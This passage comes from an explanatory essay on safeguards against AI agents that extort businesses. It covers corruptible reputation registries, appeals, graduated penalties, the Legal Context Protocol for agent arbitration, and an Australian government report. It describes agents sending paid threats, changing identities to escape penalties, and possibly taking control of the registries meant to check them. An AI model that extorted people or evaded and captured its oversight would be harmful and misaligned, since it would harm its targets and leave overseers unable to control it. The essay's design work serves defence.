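The registry may also lose very little when an agent refuses. Suppose it earns $40 a month from people looking up a supplier, and demands $500 to keep the supplier's record clean. If a supplier that refuses stays away for one month, the registry loses $40, so the demand is profitable as long as at least one supplier in thirteen pays. The registry would lose far more if its readers found out about the demands and stopped trusting it, so the safeguards have to make that outcome likely.

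The greater danger may be that registries sell clean records. A threatener that writes to a hundred clinics at once earns about $4,500, and could offer a registry part of this to hold back the complaints for a week. Neither would report the deal. The targets would have reason to, but they might assume the registry was still investigating.

### What the safeguards cost

Rival registries give an agent another place to show its record and readers an alternative if one registry is corrupt. But threateners can look for the most lenient registry, especially if agents pay for their own listings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. Similarly, Milgrom and colleagues point out that a merchant could cheat at a small fair that competed with Champagne and then return to Champagne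 in good standing. Rival registries would therefore have to share proven cases, though a mistake by one would then spread to the others.

Publishing the evidence makes invented registry entries easier to detect. If an entry includes the signed threat, anyone can check the signature. However, publication may reveal private information about the target, and reports that a threatener punished targets for refusing can make that threatener more frightening. A registry could instead publish only a fingerprint of the evidence and let an outside auditor see the full evidence.

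An appeal to a second reviewer would prevent many wrongful penalties. In the earlier example, a checker upheld 90 percent of true complaints and 5 percent of false ones, and there were ten false accusations for every real threat. If every target complained, 64 percent of the agents the checker penalized were guilty. Requiring a second, equally accurate reviewer to agree would raise that share to 97 percent if the two made mistakes independently. But the share of true complaints upheld would fall from 90 to 81 percent. The second reviewer should be a person or a different model so that its mistakes are independent.

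Appeals also take time. Suppose the glove supplier earns $1,000 a month from gloves and, if guilty, another $720 from threats. It appeals, and the decision takes a month. Excluding the supplier immediately would cost it $1,000 in profit if it is innocent, but waiting for the decision would let it keep making threats if it is guilty. The service could instead let the supplier continue serving existing customers but stop it from writing to anyone else. That would block most new threats at little cost to an innocent supplier, though existing customers would remain exposed.

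Graduated penalties start small and increase with repeated or more serious offences. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found them in many communities that had managed shared fisheries, pastures or irrigation systems for generations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, draws on her work in discussing how agents could share limited resources. Small first penalties reduce the harm from mistakes and give corrupt enforcers less to threaten with. In the earlier example, a supplier facing a $2,000 exclusion would pay up to $200 to prevent a false complaint, but at most $20 if the first penalty were $200.

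A small first penalty won't deter someone who plans to send a hundred threats in a minute and disappear. The service would have to count each target as a separate offence. It would also need persistent identities, since operators could otherwise return to the smallest penalty by changing their names.

If old entries expire, agents have a reason to reform, and a registry can't use one entry against an agent forever. But an operator can use another name until the first one's record is clean. To prevent this, the registry could count towards expiry only the months in which the agent does ordinary business under the first name.

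The most useful safeguard against a corrupt registry is probably to separate the jobs that the law merchant combines. The target would report a threat, an arbitrator would decide the case and sign the decision, and several registries would store copies. A registry couldn't invent an entry without the arbitrator's signature, and any entry it hid would still appear in the other copies. This wouldn't stop a bribed arbitrator, and every additional party would need to be paid.

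Arbitrators can also come to depend on whoever brings them the most cases. Minnesota's attorney general sued the National Arbitration Forum, an American company that handled many consumer debt disputes, alleging that it hid its financial ties to the debt collection industry. In 2009, the company agreed to stop taking consumer cases. Paying arbitrators from a common fund and assigning them at random would weaken this dependence, but honest agents would have to pay into the fund even if they never had a dispute.

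### Arbitration for agents

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, launched the Legal Context Protocol with the technology company Integra Ledger in June 2026. Google, IBM and the payments company Circle are among its founding contributors, according to the press release, Cejvan (2026), *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*. The protocol gives agents a standard way to find the terms of a deal and prove later which terms applied.

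A seller that uses the Legal Context Protocol puts a small file at a fixed address on its website. The protocol's draft specification, *The Standard*, requires only that the file contain a link to the seller's terms. Before paying, a buyer's agent downloads the terms, computes their cryptographic fingerprint and compares it with the one quoted for the transaction. The fingerprint becomes part of the payment record, and both sides keep a copy of the terms. If they later disagree, either side can recompute the fingerprint to show which document they used. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* stresses that this proves what the parties agreed but does not make the agreement enforceable.

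Sellers can also name a method for resolving disputes, a jurisdiction and a contact. *Level 4*, the Legal Context Protocol's draft section on enforcement, lets them choose the method, such as arbitration, payments held until delivery, reputation systems or lists of blocked parties. *Level 4* describes resolving disputes after a failure as uneconomic for large numbers of small transactions. That would apply to most $100 threats. In the law merchant model, the cost of complaining (C) would be greater than the award (J), so victims wouldn't complain.

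The clinics' booking service could use the protocol to publish terms that prohibit threats, set the penalties and name an independent arbitrator. An agent would accept these terms before its first booking. The agent couldn't later claim that the service had invented the rule, and the service couldn't claim that the agent had agreed to a larger fine. But the terms wouldn't bind a stranger who contacted the clinics by email and never used the service.

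A decision against an identifiable company can have legal force. According to Legal Context Protocol's website, courts in more than 170 countries can enforce AAA arbitration awards under a treaty called the New York Convention. Someone still has to find the company and its assets, so an award against an anonymous operator may be worthless.

The AAA has also begun to automate arbitration itself for a narrow class of disputes. *Practical Exposure to AI* (Didia, 2026) describes an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that rely only on documents. Both parties must opt in, and a human arbitrator reviews the decision the AI drafts. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that it is uncertain how much of this work American arbitration law allows companies to automate. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), a draft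 that expired in April 2026, proposed standard formats that agents could use to file complaints, exchange evidence and receive awards, but left the procedural rules to each provider.

The AAA sells dispute resolution and helps run the protocol that could bring it more disputes. It argues that no single party should own a shared record of terms, and it plans to hand the protocol to a neutral foundation. Until then, sellers have some protection because they can name another provider.

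### What the Australian report proposes

Reid and colleagues, from the Gradient Institute, wrote their August 2026 report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. They make no policy recommendations, but they describe measures organisations could adopt and explain who could carry them out.

Reid and colleagues suggest that when several organisations share a platform under common rules, their agreement should define acceptable conduct, name arbitrators, and specify what evidence counts. Important deals could have a cancellation period. Each organisation would sign records of what its own agents did, and a shared log would reveal any later changes to them. They point out that a signature doesn't prove the action took place, but it commits the organisation to its account. A registry that had to sign its entries would find it harder to deny having made a false one.

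One proposal conflicts with the idea that rules should be public. It would place automatic limits on agents that overuse a shared resource, but hide the trigger conditions so that agents can't exploit them. The same argument for secrecy applies to software that detects threats. A service could publish the offence and the penalty while keeping the detection method secret, but an accused agent would then need an arbitrator who could examine the method.

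In open environments, nobody can make every participant accept an agreement. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat any unfamiliar agent as potentially hostile. They want reputation systems to resist false names, encourage negative reports and be open to audit. They say no deployed system meets these requirements. They also worry that agents could take control of the registries and reputation systems that are supposed to check them.

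They exclude people who deliberately break the rules they agreed to, which would include a registry owner who sells clean records. They do imagine a shared reputation pool built from agents' reports about one another, with no operator responsible for the scores' accuracy. No single owner could then extort the listed agents, but a supplier with a false entry would have nobody to appeal to.
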